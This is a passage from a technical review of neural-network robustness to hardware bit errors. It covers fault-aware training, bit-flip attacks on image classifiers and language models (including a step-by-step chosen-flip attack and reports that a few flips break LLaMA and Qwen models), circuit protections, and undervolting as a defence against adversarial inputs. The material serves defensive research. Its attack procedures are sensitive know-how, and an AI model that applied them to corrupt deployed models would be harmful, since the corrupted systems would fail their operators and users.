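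*Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* reports energy savings of about 20% with 8-bit weights, while test error rises by less than 0.8 percentage points. With 4-bit weights, the saving is about 30% and test error rises by less than 2 points. The 30% excludes the energy saved by storing fewer bits. These figures cover only the simulated energy of SRAM accesses, so the saving for a whole accelerator would be smaller.

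The same method can protect inputs and activations, but with a greater loss of accuracy, which makes protecting all the data in SRAM much harder than protecting only the weights. Training with both input and weight errors reduced misclassification from 22.4% to 9.1% at an input error rate of 0.5%. Adding activation errors to the training raised misclassification to 9.2% even without any bit errors, about twice the level of a network trained with weight errors alone.

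### Training on one chip's errors

MATIC instead measures one chip's persistent faults and trains the network around them. This avoids training for faults that the chip doesn't have, but it requires the array-by-array measurements described earlier.

Stutz and colleagues found that a network trained on one fixed pattern of bit errors did worse when the same memory had fewer errors. The pattern affected 2.5% of bits, and the network misclassified 7.9% of images with it. When they reduced the error rate to 1%, as a higher voltage would, the network misclassified 14.1%, even though the remaining errors were all part of the original pattern. It had probably learned to rely on some of the faulty values, which returned to normal at the higher voltage.

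Clipping at 0.15 reduced misclassification under the milder errors to 8.5%, but the network still did not work with other fault patterns. At an error rate of 2.5%, it misclassified 7.4% of images with the pattern it was trained on and 61.6% with random patterns.

Training with random errors carried over much better. A network trained with per-layer clipping and a random bit error rate of 2% misclassified 7.6% of images when tested with errors measured on one chip, where the bit error rate was about 2.75%. With errors from a second chip, whose faults lined up in columns, it misclassified 7.3% at a bit error rate of about 1.08%. Training used no measurements from either chip.

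The comparison gives little reason to train on one chip's errors, at least for this network. Even on the error pattern it was trained on, the specialised network did only about as well as the general one on the first chip, although the patterns and error rates were not identical. A product whose voltage changes during use would also need a network that works at every voltage setting.

### Training with chosen bit errors

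Rakin and colleagues also tried training against their own attack, flipping one chosen bit per batch. It did not help. They attribute this to the size of the search space, since some of the about 93 million bits always remain vulnerable.

Stutz and colleagues trained with many flips at once, which required a faster attack. The original search took one to two seconds per iteration on their networks, and more flips required more iterations. Their version takes 0.15 to 0.2 seconds per iteration however many bits it may flip. It works as follows:

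1. Choose a maximum number of flips, ε, and start with a random set of flips within that limit.
2. Calculate how the loss depends on each weight.
3. Move a full-precision copy of the weights in the direction that raises the loss, then quantise it again.
4. Keep the changes only in the ε weights that moved furthest. In each of those, flip only the highest bit that changed.
5. Return to step 2 and repeat, 10 times for each batch in training and 100 times when testing a finished network.

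The training objective becomes

minimise over w: average of [ maximum over w̃ of L(f(x; w̃), y) ]

where w̃ can differ from w by at most ε flipped bits, with no more than one per weight. The training loop is the same as before, except that the attack replaces the random flips in step 3. The published algorithm also keeps the calculation without errors, although this formula leaves it out. To keep training stable, the researchers limited each component of the gradient to between −0.05 and 0.05.

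The table shows the worst result for each CIFAR-10 network across 80 attack runs. All the networks used robust quantisation, and the defended ones also used clipping at 0.05. Adversarial training used up to 160 bit flips.

| Training | 160 chosen flips | 320 | 480 | 640 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further protection | 91.2% | 91.2% | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| Clipping only | 20.5% | 60.8% | 79.1% | 83.9% |
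| Clipping and random errors (2%) | 14.7% | 33.9% | 54.2% | 80.4% |
| Clipping and chosen errors | 15.2% | 26.2% | 55.1% | 77.4% |

In the main result, training against chosen flips kept test error to 26.22% with up to 320 chosen flips, compared with more than 90% for the undefended network. Random error training, the simpler method, provided most of the benefit for this network and did slightly better at 160 and 480 flips. At a rate of 2%, it exposes the network to about 880,000 flips per step, around 110,000 of them in top bits, which appears to create much of the same redundancy.

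Adversarial training had a clearer advantage on MNIST. With 240 chosen bit flips, the adversarially trained network misclassified 41.7% of digits, compared with 81.2% for the network trained on random errors. Training against attacks that pushed the network towards a particular wrong answer reduced the error rate further, to 31.2%.

These results depend heavily on the strength of the test attack. One version of the attack, designed to raise the loss across the whole undefended CIFAR-10 network, caused only 8.5% of images to be misclassified with 320 bit flips. Pushing every image towards the same wrong class raised the figure to 91.2%. An earlier defence, which stored weights as single bits, seemed to require 541 flips to break, but a later targeted attack broke it with 35.

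Network design also affects how many flips an attack needs. The networks that Rakin and colleagues attacked used batch normalisation, which rescales values in each layer using statistics from many images. Stutz and colleagues normally used group normalisation, which calculates those statistics separately for each image. After 160 flips from the original bit-flip attack, their clipped network with batch normalisation misclassified 89.5% of images, while the one with group normalisation misclassified 14.8%. The familiar figure of 10 to 20 flips therefore doesn't apply to every network.

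The defences also worked less well on TinyImageNet, a harder image task with 200 classes, where an undefended network misclassified about 37% of images even without bit errors. With 160 chosen flips, the undefended network misclassified 99.8% of images and the adversarially trained network 61.1%. With 240 flips, the adversarially trained network misclassified 97.7%. An attacker who can flip more bits than the training allowed for may therefore remove nearly all the protection.

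### Language models

The gap between random and chosen errors is even larger in transformers, the networks behind most language models. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) simulated bit errors in models with 8-bit weights. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, and counted a value above 100 as a failure.

At a random bit error rate of 0.03%, Qwen2.5-7B, the largest model in this test, had about 15.7 million flipped bits but failed in only 3.4% of 1,000 trials. Three other models failed in 0.1% or 0.2% of trials. When Liu and Chen used progressive bit search to choose which bits to flip, all eight models they attacked failed after 2 to 18 flips.

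Liu and Chen traced rare failures from random bit errors in OPT-125M, the smaller model they examined most closely, to one unusually large activation. It reached about 6, while its neighbours mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. The same error in a weight therefore produces an error in the result at least 30 times larger when the weight is multiplied by this activation than by most of its neighbours. In the failures they traced, a single flipped bit in a weight connected to this activation was enough to cause the failure.

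Other studies describe similar damage:

- *BitFlipScope* (2025) summarises an attack that reduced the accuracy of an 8-bit version of LLaMA3-8B from 67.3% to 0% with three flips.
- Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), in *SBFA*, reduced Qwen, LLaMA and Gemma models to below chance on two standard tests with a single flip. The changed weight stayed within its layer's normal range, so a check for extreme values would not catch it.
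- *SilentStriker* (2025) describes an attack that used 50 flips to reduce the 32-billion-parameter QwQ-32B model to below 10% accuracy while its text still read almost naturally.

Protecting a short list of dangerous bits does not stop a targeted attack. *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested an idealised defence for language models that carry out tasks with software tools. The defender knew which bits the attack would choose and blocked up to 100 of them. The attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time, presumably because other bits worked almost as well.

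Retraining models of this size takes a lot of computation. Random error training calculates two gradients per step instead of one. Adversarial training with ten attack iterations calculates about twelve, so training a large language model this way would take far more computation. Liu and Chen also warn that retraining may reduce a model's ordinary performance.

Their alternative changes the model without retraining it. Before each protected layer, it applies a rotation that spreads large activations over many positions, and it applies the matching rotation to the stored weights:

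Y = XW = (XQ)(QᵀW)

Here X holds the activations, W the weights and Y the layer's output. Q is the rotation, and QᵀQ equals the identity matrix, so the two rotations cancel and the output stays the same, apart from small rounding differences when the new weights are quantised. Spreading an activation of 6 over 256 positions, for example, reduces its contribution at each position to 6/√256, or 0.375, so the error from a flipped weight bit is multiplied by a much smaller number.

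With this protection, none of the four models failed in 1,000 random trials each. Under progressive bit search, OPT-125M failed after 79 flips and Qwen2.5-0.5B after 99, while the other six models did not fail within the 100 flips tested. An existing rotation method, designed to improve low-precision models, did almost as well on most of the larger models, so spreading out the activations seems to matter more than the details of the new method.

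On an NVIDIA H200 GPU, the rotations made processing a prompt 5.2% to 14.1% slower and generating each token 0.5% to 9.8% slower. They protect only the weights of the main linear layers, so an attacker could still target the word embeddings, the normalisation parameters or the scale factors that convert stored integers back into weights. A single wrong scale factor can change a whole group of weights.

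The random error rate in these tests was also much lower than the 1% that Stutz and colleagues used for image classifiers, so the results do not show that a large language model could run at the same reduced SRAM voltage.

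## Circuit and system protections against voltage faults

Error-tolerant training prepares a network for bit errors without changing the chip. Engineers can also change the chip, or the system around it, to prevent, detect or correct voltage faults, or to limit the damage. They designed most of these protections to save energy and assumed that faults would be random, so a protection that works well at low voltage may still fail against an attacker.

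### Prevention

The most direct protection is a hardware limit that accepts only approved pairs of voltage and frequency, as Qiu and colleagues recommend. The hardware would also have to check the order in which voltage and frequency change, and an SRAM with its own supply would need its own minimum voltage.

If one table has to suit the slowest chip at its worst temperature and age, most chips waste power by running at a higher voltage than they need. Raising the voltage from 0.7 to 0.75 volts for safety increases dynamic power by about 15%. The limit also applies only to the voltage that software requests, so it does not stop attacks from a power-wasting circuit nearby or from someone with access to the regulator.

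A small circuit can boost the SRAM supply voltage only during reads and writes. The memory can stay at a low voltage the rest of the time because idle cells keep their data at voltages where access would cause errors. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* reports that the 2019 paper that supplied the 14-nanometre error rates used boosting to run SRAM without errors at low voltage, which required some extra power and area.

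Boosting also reduces the energy saved by running at low voltage. If the memory idles at 0.54 volts and needs 0.6 volts for an access, each access uses about 23% more energy than it would at 0.54 volts. The remaining savings come from lower leakage and from other circuits that share the low supply. A booster that adds a fixed amount to the supply would still leave the memory with too little voltage if an attacker lowered the supply. It also doesn't protect the arithmetic units.

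Designers can instead use sturdier memory cells. A common eight-transistor design adds two transistors for reading, so reading no longer disturbs the stored bit. *MATIC* reports that alternative cells usually take more area, use more power or run more slowly, which is a reason to reserve them for the most important bits. In an 8-bit weight, the top two bits account for 75% of the average change caused by random flips. Using eight-transistor cells for those two bits and ordinary cells for the other six increases the total transistor count of the cells by about 8%.

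This works well against random flips. An attacker who can choose bits could still flip the third bit, which changes the weight by 32 steps, and compensate by attacking more weights. Sturdier cells also have a Vmin, so a large enough voltage drop corrupts them too.

### Detection

A voltage monitor measures the supply directly, but it has to sample quickly. The on-chip monitor in the *DFAulted* experiments was too slow to catch every dip.

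A timing monitor instead detects the signal delays that low voltage causes. The Razor method samples a signal at the clock edge and again slightly later. If the two samples differ, the signal arrived late and the first sample may be wrong.

Kulkarni, Tokunaga and colleagues (2016) used double sampling in a register file, a small, fast memory that feeds a processor's arithmetic units. Their circuit compares the value being read with a slightly delayed copy. If only the delayed copy misses the clock edge, the value is still correct but arrived just in time. The circuit can then adjust the voltage or clock before an error occurs. This works well for slow changes, such as those caused by temperature and ageing, but for sudden voltage drops the circuit relies on detecting errors and recovering from them.

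Monitors can also use the memory's own cells. On its 65-nanometre chip, *MATIC* uses selected SRAM cells to warn early that the voltage is getting too low. This suits gradual changes, but a 10-nanosecond disturbance, like those in DeepStrike, could begin and end between two checks.

Double sampling has two blind spots that matter for security:

- **Very late signals.** If a signal misses both samples, they agree on the old value and the monitor raises no alarm. DeepStrike's duplication faults, in which the previous result appears again, could escape detection this way.
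- **Flipped cells.** A memory cell that has already flipped can deliver its wrong bit on time, so both samples agree. The monitor catches slow reads but not failed writes or bits that flipped earlier.

### A chip with built-in fault detection

Maji, Lee and colleagues from MIT and Northeastern University added fault detection to a 28-nanometre accelerator with 16 processing elements. In their 2023 paper, *An Energy-Efficient Neural Network Accelerator with Improved Protections Against Fault-Attacks*, they call it the first demonstration of this kind on a dedicated chip. Their example is a smart card that recognises its owner's thumbprint. The model is in external DRAM, so an attacker could corrupt the weights or inputs on their way to the chip. An attacker could also disturb the arithmetic afterwards.

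The first check covers the weights:

1. Before deployment, the developer replaces the lowest bit of each weight with a parity bit, which makes the number of 1s even. The weight 13, or 00001101, becomes 12, or 00001100.
2. The developer groups the weights into blocks of 64, puts all the bits from the same position together and encrypts them with Craft, a lightweight cipher.
3. The chip decrypts each block as it arrives and checks the parity of all 64 weights.

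Parity alone misses any even number of flips. If the data is encrypted, changing one encrypted bit scrambles many bits after decryption. Each of the 64 weights in the block then has about a 50% chance of passing the parity check, so the chance that they all pass is (1/2)⁶⁴, or about 5 in 10²⁰. An attacker without the key cannot choose flips that cancel out. The inputs go through the same check.

The scheme needs almost no extra memory, whereas a 64-bit cryptographic checksum for each block would add 12.5%. Maji and colleagues call the loss of accuracy almost negligible.

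The second check covers the arithmetic. The cipher keeps running while the network computes, and a parity circuit checks it for errors. Ciphers are very sensitive to faults, so a disturbance that corrupts the network's calculations should usually corrupt the cipher too. The design therefore doesn't need a separate check for each type of calculation.

Together the checks add 5.9% to the chip's area and raise the energy per MAC by 37%, from 1.37 to 1.88 picojoules at 0.6 volts and 25 MHz. The paper's abstract gives only the area increase, which understates the overhead. For comparison, an older AES chip that duplicated its whole datapath needed 104% more area.

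The researchers attacked the chip with electromagnetic pulses from a probe 4 millimetres wide. They first switched the protections off to find the most vulnerable position, then switched them on and made 100,000 attempts each on the model, the inputs and the calculations, all of which the chip detected. If the attempts were independent, zero misses in 100,000 is consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 0.003%. Lee and colleagues also report that the detector caught 3 million clock glitches.

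Maji and colleagues do not report testing the detector with voltage glitches. It should respond to many of them, because a drop in a shared supply reaches both the cipher and the arithmetic units. However, if the cipher's signals have more timing slack than those in the multipliers, a small drop could corrupt a multiplication without affecting the cipher. A drop confined to a separate SRAM supply might not affect the cipher at all.

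Lee and colleagues also note that a precisely aimed fault can hit the accelerator without touching the detector. The tests with the 4-millimetre probe did not cover this case. The chip detects errors but does not correct them. It can request the data again or repeat the calculation, but an attacker who keeps causing faults could use this response to slow the system down.

### Why single-error correction fails

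An error-correcting code adds check bits to each word so that the memory can find and repair wrong bits. The usual type, SECDED, corrects one wrong bit per word and detects two. A 64-bit word needs 8 check bits, which increases the storage needed by 12.5%.

At a bit error rate of 1%, too many words have more than one error. If errors are independent, the binomial formula gives

P(two or more errors) = 1 − P(none) − P(one)

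= 1 − 0.99⁶⁴ − 64 × 0.01 × 0.99⁶³

= 1 − 0.5256 − 0.3398 ≈ 0.135

The probability that a word has errors the code cannot correct is therefore 13.5%, the figure given in *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*. Each word holds eight 8-bit weights, so a network with 5.5 million weights fills 687,500 words, and about 92,500 of them would have uncorrectable errors. The check bits can also fail if they run at the same low supply voltage, and counting all 72 bits raises the probability to 16.2%.

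The code still corrects every word that has only one wrong bit, which removes slightly more than half of the wrong bits and leaves an error rate of about 0.47%. At a similar rate, 0.5%, the ordinary 8-bit network in the earlier tests misclassified 24.8% of images.

At a bit error rate of 0.1%, only about 0.2% of 64-bit words would have two or more errors, so the code should work much better just below Vmin. But when Toca-Díaz and colleagues simulated SECDED on each 16-bit activation, average accuracy still fell by nearly 20% at 0.57 volts. The FPGA memory that supplied their fault maps had only about 0.07% faulty bits even at 0.54 volts. If faults at that rate were independent, about 6 in 100,000 16-bit words would have two or more, so clustered faults are probably part of the reason for the accuracy loss. In their shorter study, which covers fewer networks, accuracy began to fall at 0.56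 volts.

An attacker who can choose which bits to flip needs only two flips in the same word to exceed what the error-correcting code can correct. With three flips, the decoder may treat the pattern as a single error and change a correct bit.

SECDED protects only stored data. For arithmetic, a common method is to run three copies of a circuit and take the majority result. *Fault-Tolerant Deep Learning* (2022) describes a lower-overhead version that triplicates only selected parts of the adders, chosen by which output bits they affect. A drop in a shared supply slows all three copies at once, so they may all produce the same wrong result.

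### Replacing faulty values

If correcting a faulty value takes too many resources, the chip can replace it with a less harmful one. Suppose a fault flips the top bit of the weight 13, turning it into −115. Word masking, which sets the whole weight to zero, reduces the error from 128 steps to 13.

Bit masking changes only the faulty bits, setting each to the value of the sign bit. If a stored 13 becomes 77 because the bit worth 64 flips, masking restores it to 13. If the bit worth 8 is faulty instead, masking gives 5, which is wrong but closer to zero. *Fault-Tolerant Deep Learning* summarises Minerva, an accelerator design framework that combined bit masking with Razor detection. Minerva tolerated fault probabilities above 0.1% and used 2.7 times less power.

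Bit masking cannot repair a faulty sign bit, and it copies a wrong sign into other faulty positions. *On the Resilience of RTL NN Accelerators* (2018) repairs the sign by copying the bit next to it, which is usually the same in small numbers. In tests on faulty registers, combining this method with bit masking and word masking produced 47.3% less inference error than bit masking alone and 44.1% less than word masking alone. Those tests assumed that the chip detects every fault and knows which bits are wrong.

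Similar methods exist for arithmetic. *Training Modern Deep Neural Networks for Memory-Fault Robustness* (2019) describes one that skips the operation after a timing violation, which has the same effect as setting that operation's weight to zero. Another adds a low-precision copy of the arithmetic unit to limit the error in the full result. *GreenTPU* (2019) looks for patterns in the causes of timing errors on a TPU running at very low voltage, but faults an attacker injects need not follow those patterns.

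Most of the overhead of masking comes from detecting faults, and Toca-Díaz and colleagues warn that double sampling may use a lot of power. Masking also works only while faults are fairly rare. An attacker who triggers the detector on most reads could force most of the weights to zero, making the network useless even if the detector caught every error.

### Shift-and-Safe

Shift-and-Safe protects activations without detecting faults at run time. After manufacture, tests identify the faulty cells, and two control bits record the state of each 16-bit word. The memory then treats each activation according to where the faults are:

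- **Lower byte only.** The memory shifts every bit except the sign two places to the left before storing the value, and shifts it back when reading. This discards the two highest bits below the sign, which are nearly always 0. A fault in a given cell then causes an error only a quarter as large.
- **Upper byte only.** The memory shifts the value and then reverses the order of its bits, as in the earlier repair scheme.
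- **Both bytes.** The memory stores a copy in a safe bank, a part of the same memory that stays at 0.6 volts and is usually unused.

In one of the paper's 8-bit examples, a faulty cell turns −3.75 into −2.75. With the shift, the chip reads −3.5, so the error falls from 1 to 0.25.

In simulation, the technique preserved accuracy at 0.52 volts and mostly restored it at 0.51, where more than half of the activations had faults. The extra circuits and control bits increased the area of the activation memory by 15.4%. Inference took 1.8% longer on average at 0.52 volts, but half of the networks slowed severely at 0.51 volts because they used the safe bank so often.

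Shift-and-Safe saves a modest amount of energy. At 0.52 volts, the activation memory used 11% less energy than a conventional one at its Vmin of 0.6 volts, and 40% less than one at the normal 0.9 volts. Lowering a conventional memory from 0.9 to 0.6 volts, which causes no errors, would therefore save about 33%, so a designer could get most of the saving without Shift-and-Safe.

The method also works better with 16-bit activations than with the 8-bit ones many accelerators use. With 8 bits, the discarded bits are needed more often, and the shift reduced average accuracy by 3.2%.

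The fixed fault map is the main security weakness. Toca-Díaz and colleagues exclude voltage noise and other unpredictable faults. If an attacker lowers the voltage below the level used in testing, more cells fail, but the control bits still mark them as reliable.

### Assigning layers by fault tolerance

Some devices divide a network between two or more accelerators. *AFarePart* (Debnath, Guha and colleagues, 2025) assigns the most sensitive layers to the more reliable hardware to reduce the harm from faults.

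Their program starts with 60 random assignments of layers to accelerators. It estimates the latency and energy of each, then injects simulated bit flips to measure the loss of accuracy. Over 60 generations, it combines and alters the best assignments. During use, an accuracy loss of more than 1% triggers a new search based on current conditions.

The researchers simulated two research accelerators, Eyeriss and SIMBA, and compared the method with CNNParted, an existing tool that considers only latency and energy. The table gives results with faults in both weights and inputs. Each of the lowest four bits in a 16-bit value had a 20% chance of flipping.

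| Network | Accuracy with CNNParted | Accuracy with AFarePart | Change in latency | Change in energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 41.5% | 69.2% | +14% | −12% |
| SqueezeNet | 38.2% | 61.8% | +17% | +40% |
| ResNet18 | 70.5% | 81.2% | +2% | +7% |

The headline improvement of 27.7% is AlexNet's gain in percentage points. Debnath and colleagues report an average energy overhead of 4.3%, which is close to the increase in total energy across all their tests. SqueezeNet uses so little energy that its large percentage increase barely affects the total. Averaging the percentage changes instead gives about 13%.

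Flipping the lowest four bits changes a 16-bit value by at most 15 steps out of 65,536, so the low accuracy with CNNParted is surprising. Debnath and colleagues explain that small errors accumulate from layer to layer. They also acknowledge that errors in the highest bits need other protection, and an attacker would prefer to cause those errors. Repeating the search is far too slow to stop a brief voltage glitch. An attacker who learned the assignment could use it to find which accelerator runs the sensitive layers.

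### Protection against deliberate faults

Error correction, Shift-and-Safe and AFarePart all rely on predictions of where faults are likely to occur. They can reduce the damage from an imprecise attack, but an attacker who controls where the faults occur can avoid the cases they handle. Preventive measures, such as hardware limits that block unsafe settings, do not need these predictions. However, a hardware limit only stops attacks that use the settings it blocks.

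The encrypted parity check protects best against bit flips chosen by an attacker, because its security depends on a secret key. But Maji and colleagues describe it as checking data on arrival, so weights that flip later in undervolted SRAM would need another check when the chip reads them.

Few of these methods cover both memory and arithmetic. Voltage limits can if they include every supply. Designers can also add timing monitors to both, but these miss bits that have already flipped. The MIT and Northeastern chip checks incoming data and arithmetic but not data already in SRAM. A designer could narrow that gap by adding error detection to the SRAM and a fault sensor to each separate supply. The overhead of this combination is unclear from the published figures, and the chip would still need to respond safely when it detects a fault, for example by stopping the inference before it returns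 a wrong answer.

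## Undervolting as a defence against adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one that an attacker has changed slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. In an image, the change can be too small for a person to notice. Since 2020, several research groups have proposed running the chip at low voltage as a defence. The errors this causes might disrupt a change that the attacker tuned to the exact network, and the chip would use less power.

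### Why small errors might help

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) makes an adversarial image in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the original image, ε is the largest permitted change to a pixel, and ∇ₓL measures how the network's loss changes with each pixel. The method moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this in smaller steps. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that causes a wrong prediction. HopSkipJump uses only the network's predictions on many queries.

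An attack that changes an image only slightly tends to leave it just inside the wrong class. Suppose a network scores the correct class 5 points above the highest-scoring wrong class for the original image, but 0.2 points below it after the attack. Errors from undervolting that shift this difference by about half a point could often restore the correct answer, but would hardly ever change the answer for the original image. If the errors also vary between runs, the attacker gets a different gradient each time and may change pixels in the wrong direction. The attacker can respond by changing the image more or by averaging many gradients.

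*Defensive Approximation* (2020) proposed a similar defence that replaces exact multipliers with deliberately imprecise ones, whereas undervolting needs no new multiplier. *Exploring DNN Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks Using Approximate Multipliers* (2024) tested newer imprecise multipliers and found that they raised accuracy under attack by up to 10% and lowered ordinary accuracy by up to 7%.

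### Processor faults in simulated networks

*SecureVolt* (Islam, Alouani and Khasawneh, 2023) measured faults on an Intel processor by repeating the same multiplications at falling voltages. The wrong bits appeared in different places from run to run, and the same two numbers sometimes gave a wrong product in one run and the correct product in another. Addition, subtraction and logical operations produced no faults.

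The researchers added random faults to five image classifiers in software and attacked the faulty networks. They did not run any network on the undervolted processor. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

| Faults per multiplication | Ordinary images | Carlini–Wagner attack | HopSkipJump attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 10.4% | 1.5% |
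| 1 in 1,000,000 | 70.9% | 29.9% | 12.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 69.8% | 66.0% | 38.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 68.1% | 11.3% | 66.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 21.4% | 8.5% | 17.7% |

The best fault rate against one attack works poorly against the other, so a chip with a fixed voltage could not defend this network well against both.

Islam and colleagues report that undervolting reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs by 1.4 to 2.9 percentage points. Their figure for LeNet-5 is for a fault rate of 1 in 100,000. The best protection against Carlini–Wagner and HopSkipJump required a fault rate of 1 in 10,000, which reduced accuracy by 13.4 points.

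The measured faults may also differ from those in a real network. The published examples are multiplications of integers larger than 100 million, whereas the Plundervolt test described earlier produced no faults in an 8-bit network, whose values are far smaller. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that undervolting cannot protect models that compute with values close to zero. They estimate the power saving from a simulated 45-nanometre circuit, which used 10% to 41% less dynamic power at the voltages they tried.

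### Detection by running twice

Majumdar, Samavatian and colleagues proposed two designs in *Using Undervolting as an on-Device Defense Against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks* (2021). The correction design runs each image once at low voltage and accepts the answer, which was right for about half of the adversarial images. The detection design runs each image at normal voltage and again at low voltage, and flags the image if the answers differ.

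The researchers undervolted an FPGA board, but its processor shared a power supply with the accelerator and crashed frequently at the voltages that caused errors. They therefore injected random bit flips into the accelerator's arithmetic units and ran further tests in software. The two sets of results agreed closely, but both came from injected errors, so the agreement does not show that real undervolting would have the same effect.

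The ten attacks were variants of four methods: FGSM, DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner and EAD. Detection averaged 90% for VGG16 on ImageNet and 77% for DenseNet on CIFAR-10, though DenseNet was tested against only eight of the ten. These results required fine-tuning the network with errors present to match the class probabilities it produces without errors. With ordinary fine-tuning, the averages were 76% and 56%.

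FGSM and DeepFool, which succeed if the network gives any wrong answer, were the hardest to detect. In one ImageNet test, the fine-tuned network detected 70% of FGSM images and 76% of DeepFool images, but at least 92% of the images from every other attack.

False alarms would be a problem in practice. At one setting, the system handled 92.9% of unaltered ImageNet images correctly and detected 85.2% of adversarial ones. If one image in 1,000 were adversarial and the remaining 7.1% of unaltered images triggered alarms, about 99% of alarms would be false.

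Correction used 28% to 33% less energy than normal inference, while detection used about 70% more because it runs the network twice.

### Bit errors in mixed SRAM

In *Exposing the Robustness and Vulnerability of Hybrid 8T-6T SRAM Memory Architectures*, Moitra and Panda (2020) used memory errors instead. They simulated a 22-nanometre SRAM that, like the mixed design described earlier, stores the highest bits of each activation in eight-transistor cells, so low voltage corrupts only the lower bits. They applied these errors to three early layers of VGG19 and ResNet-18.

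Undervolting reportedly gave 2% to 8% higher accuracy under FGSM, the only attack tested. Ordinary accuracy fell by 2.6 to 2.9 percentage points for VGG19 and by 6.1 to 7.1 for ResNet-18. These losses make the benefit hard to judge, because the graphs show the gap between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack. If errors lowered ordinary accuracy by 7 points and left accuracy under attack unchanged, the gap would shrink by 7 points even though the network was no more robust.

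Using eight-transistor cells for the remaining layers let the whole activation memory run at low voltage. This memory used about 35% less energy than an ordinary SRAM but took up 30% more area.

### Undervolting a GPU during training

*Faults That Fortify*, from August 2026, is the only one of the four studies to test robustness with faults from real undervolted hardware. It trained LeNet, VGG-6 and MobileNetV3 on an NVIDIA RTX 3090 at 19% to 22% below the normal voltage, with the clock unchanged, and tested them at normal voltage. Networks trained at low voltage were more accurate under PGD, the only attack tested, although the gain was smaller for MobileNetV3. The benefit remained when training included adversarial images, which is an established defence.

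This defence works differently from the other three. A trained network was almost equally accurate at low and normal voltage on this GPU, so undervolting during inference would probably have done little to counter an adversarial image. The researchers suggest instead that faults during training steer the network towards solutions that are less sensitive to small changes.

That explanation needs further testing, because the billion-multiplication test described earlier suggests that faults were rare, and the researchers did not compare undervolting with software noise of the same size. The reported power saving of 34% to 39% is close to what we would expect if power scales with the square of the voltage, so it may have been calculated rather than measured.

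Errors on dedicated accelerators may be much larger than on this GPU. *CREATE* (2026) analysed a 22-nanometre systolic array with 8-bit multipliers and found frequent, large timing errors in the high bits, where signals usually take longer to arrive. Large arrays also have more units that can fail. *ThUnderVolt* (2018) estimates that an array of about 65,000 multiply-accumulate units would have at least one error in half of all clock cycles if each unit failed once in 100,000 cycles. That is roughly the fault rate that worked best in many of the simulations by Islam and colleagues.

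### An attacker who averages over the errors

Random errors make each gradient unreliable but do not hide the average. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that seven defences from the ICLR 2018 machine-learning conference relied on hiding useful gradients. Against a randomised defence, an attacker can run the same image k times and average the results:

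g = (1/k) · Σ ∇ₓLᵢ

where Lᵢ is the loss on run i. *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) describes this method, which is called expectation over transformation.

If the errors are independent, averaging k runs reduces the noise in proportion to 1/√k. For example, if a pixel's true gradient is 1 and the errors add noise with a standard deviation of 10, a single run gives the correct sign about 54% of the time. Averaging 400 runs reduces the standard deviation to 0.5 and gives the correct sign about 98% of the time.

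None of the four undervolting studies reports an attack that averages gradients in this way.

| Study | Faults in the robustness tests | How the attack dealt with them |
|---|---|---|
| Islam and colleagues | Simulated, based on measured processor faults | Ran on the faulty network without reported averaging |
| Majumdar and colleagues | Injected into an FPGA and simulated in software | Two attacks used random errors or another device's errors |
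| Moitra and Panda | Simulated | Calculated gradients without the errors |
| *Faults That Fortify* | Real, but only during training | Had nothing to average, because inference had no faults |

Results from Islam and colleagues suggest that averaging would weaken their defence. Attackers with full access to the network did worse than those who saw only its outputs, even though full access also allows the simpler, output-only attack. The researchers attribute this to the effect of faults on the gradients, and averaging reduces that effect.

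LeNet-5 also kept about 78% accuracy against the Carlini–Wagner attack as the permitted change per pixel rose, in a test that allowed changes of up to 1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as in the paper's description of the attack, a change of 0.5 is enough to turn every image the same grey. If accuracy stayed at 78% beyond that point, the attack failed to find adversarial images that must exist.

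The mixed-SRAM result has a similar weakness. In *Efficiency-driven Hardware Optimization for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks*, Bhattacharjee, Moitra and Panda (2021) attribute hardware noise's protective effect to gradient obfuscation.

Majumdar and colleagues came closest to testing an attacker who knows about the defence. One attacker added random errors while preparing adversarial images, and the system detected 88% to 100% of those images, depending on the error rate. Another attacker prepared the images on a different device with the same defence, and the system detected 81% to 100% of them.

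Neither attacker had the victim's own device, which matters because this defence relies on errors that recur in the same places on each chip. An attacker who measured those errors would face a nearly fixed network and could attack it with little or no averaging. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) points out that averaging does not remove a fixed bias. Here, however, the bias is part of the network the attacker wants to fool, so gradients from the victim's device would include it.

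Evidence from other noisy defences is mixed. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues used adaptive attacks to cut a randomised defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11% (*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, 2024). Popovic, Paudel and colleagues warn that a defence that passes the usual checks may still owe its success to hidden gradients (*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, 2022).

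*The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing* (2024) found that noise in chips that compute inside analogue memory made them difficult to attack using the hardware itself, at least when the attacker had limited access to it. *The Unlikely Hero* (2024) tested noise against an attacker who chose which weight bits to flip. The attacker did best with a single noisy gradient, so averaging several is not always necessary.

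### Less margin against deliberate faults

A chip that runs at a voltage chosen to cause errors has no safety margin left. On the Intel processor that Islam and colleagues tested, lowering the voltage by 8 millivolts raised the fault rate from 1 in a billion multiplications to 1 in 100,000. Towards the end of that range, every 3-millivolt reduction multiplied the rate by ten. If this continued, another 6 millivolts would raise it to 1 in 1,000, the rate at which ResNet-18's accuracy on ordinary inputs fell to 21%. One of the shared-supply attacks described earlier lowered a processor's voltage by 188 millivolts, although on a different chip.

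The error region was similarly narrow on the FPGA that Majumdar and colleagues tested. It began only about 12 millivolts above the voltage at which the system stopped working, and the processor often crashed within that range.

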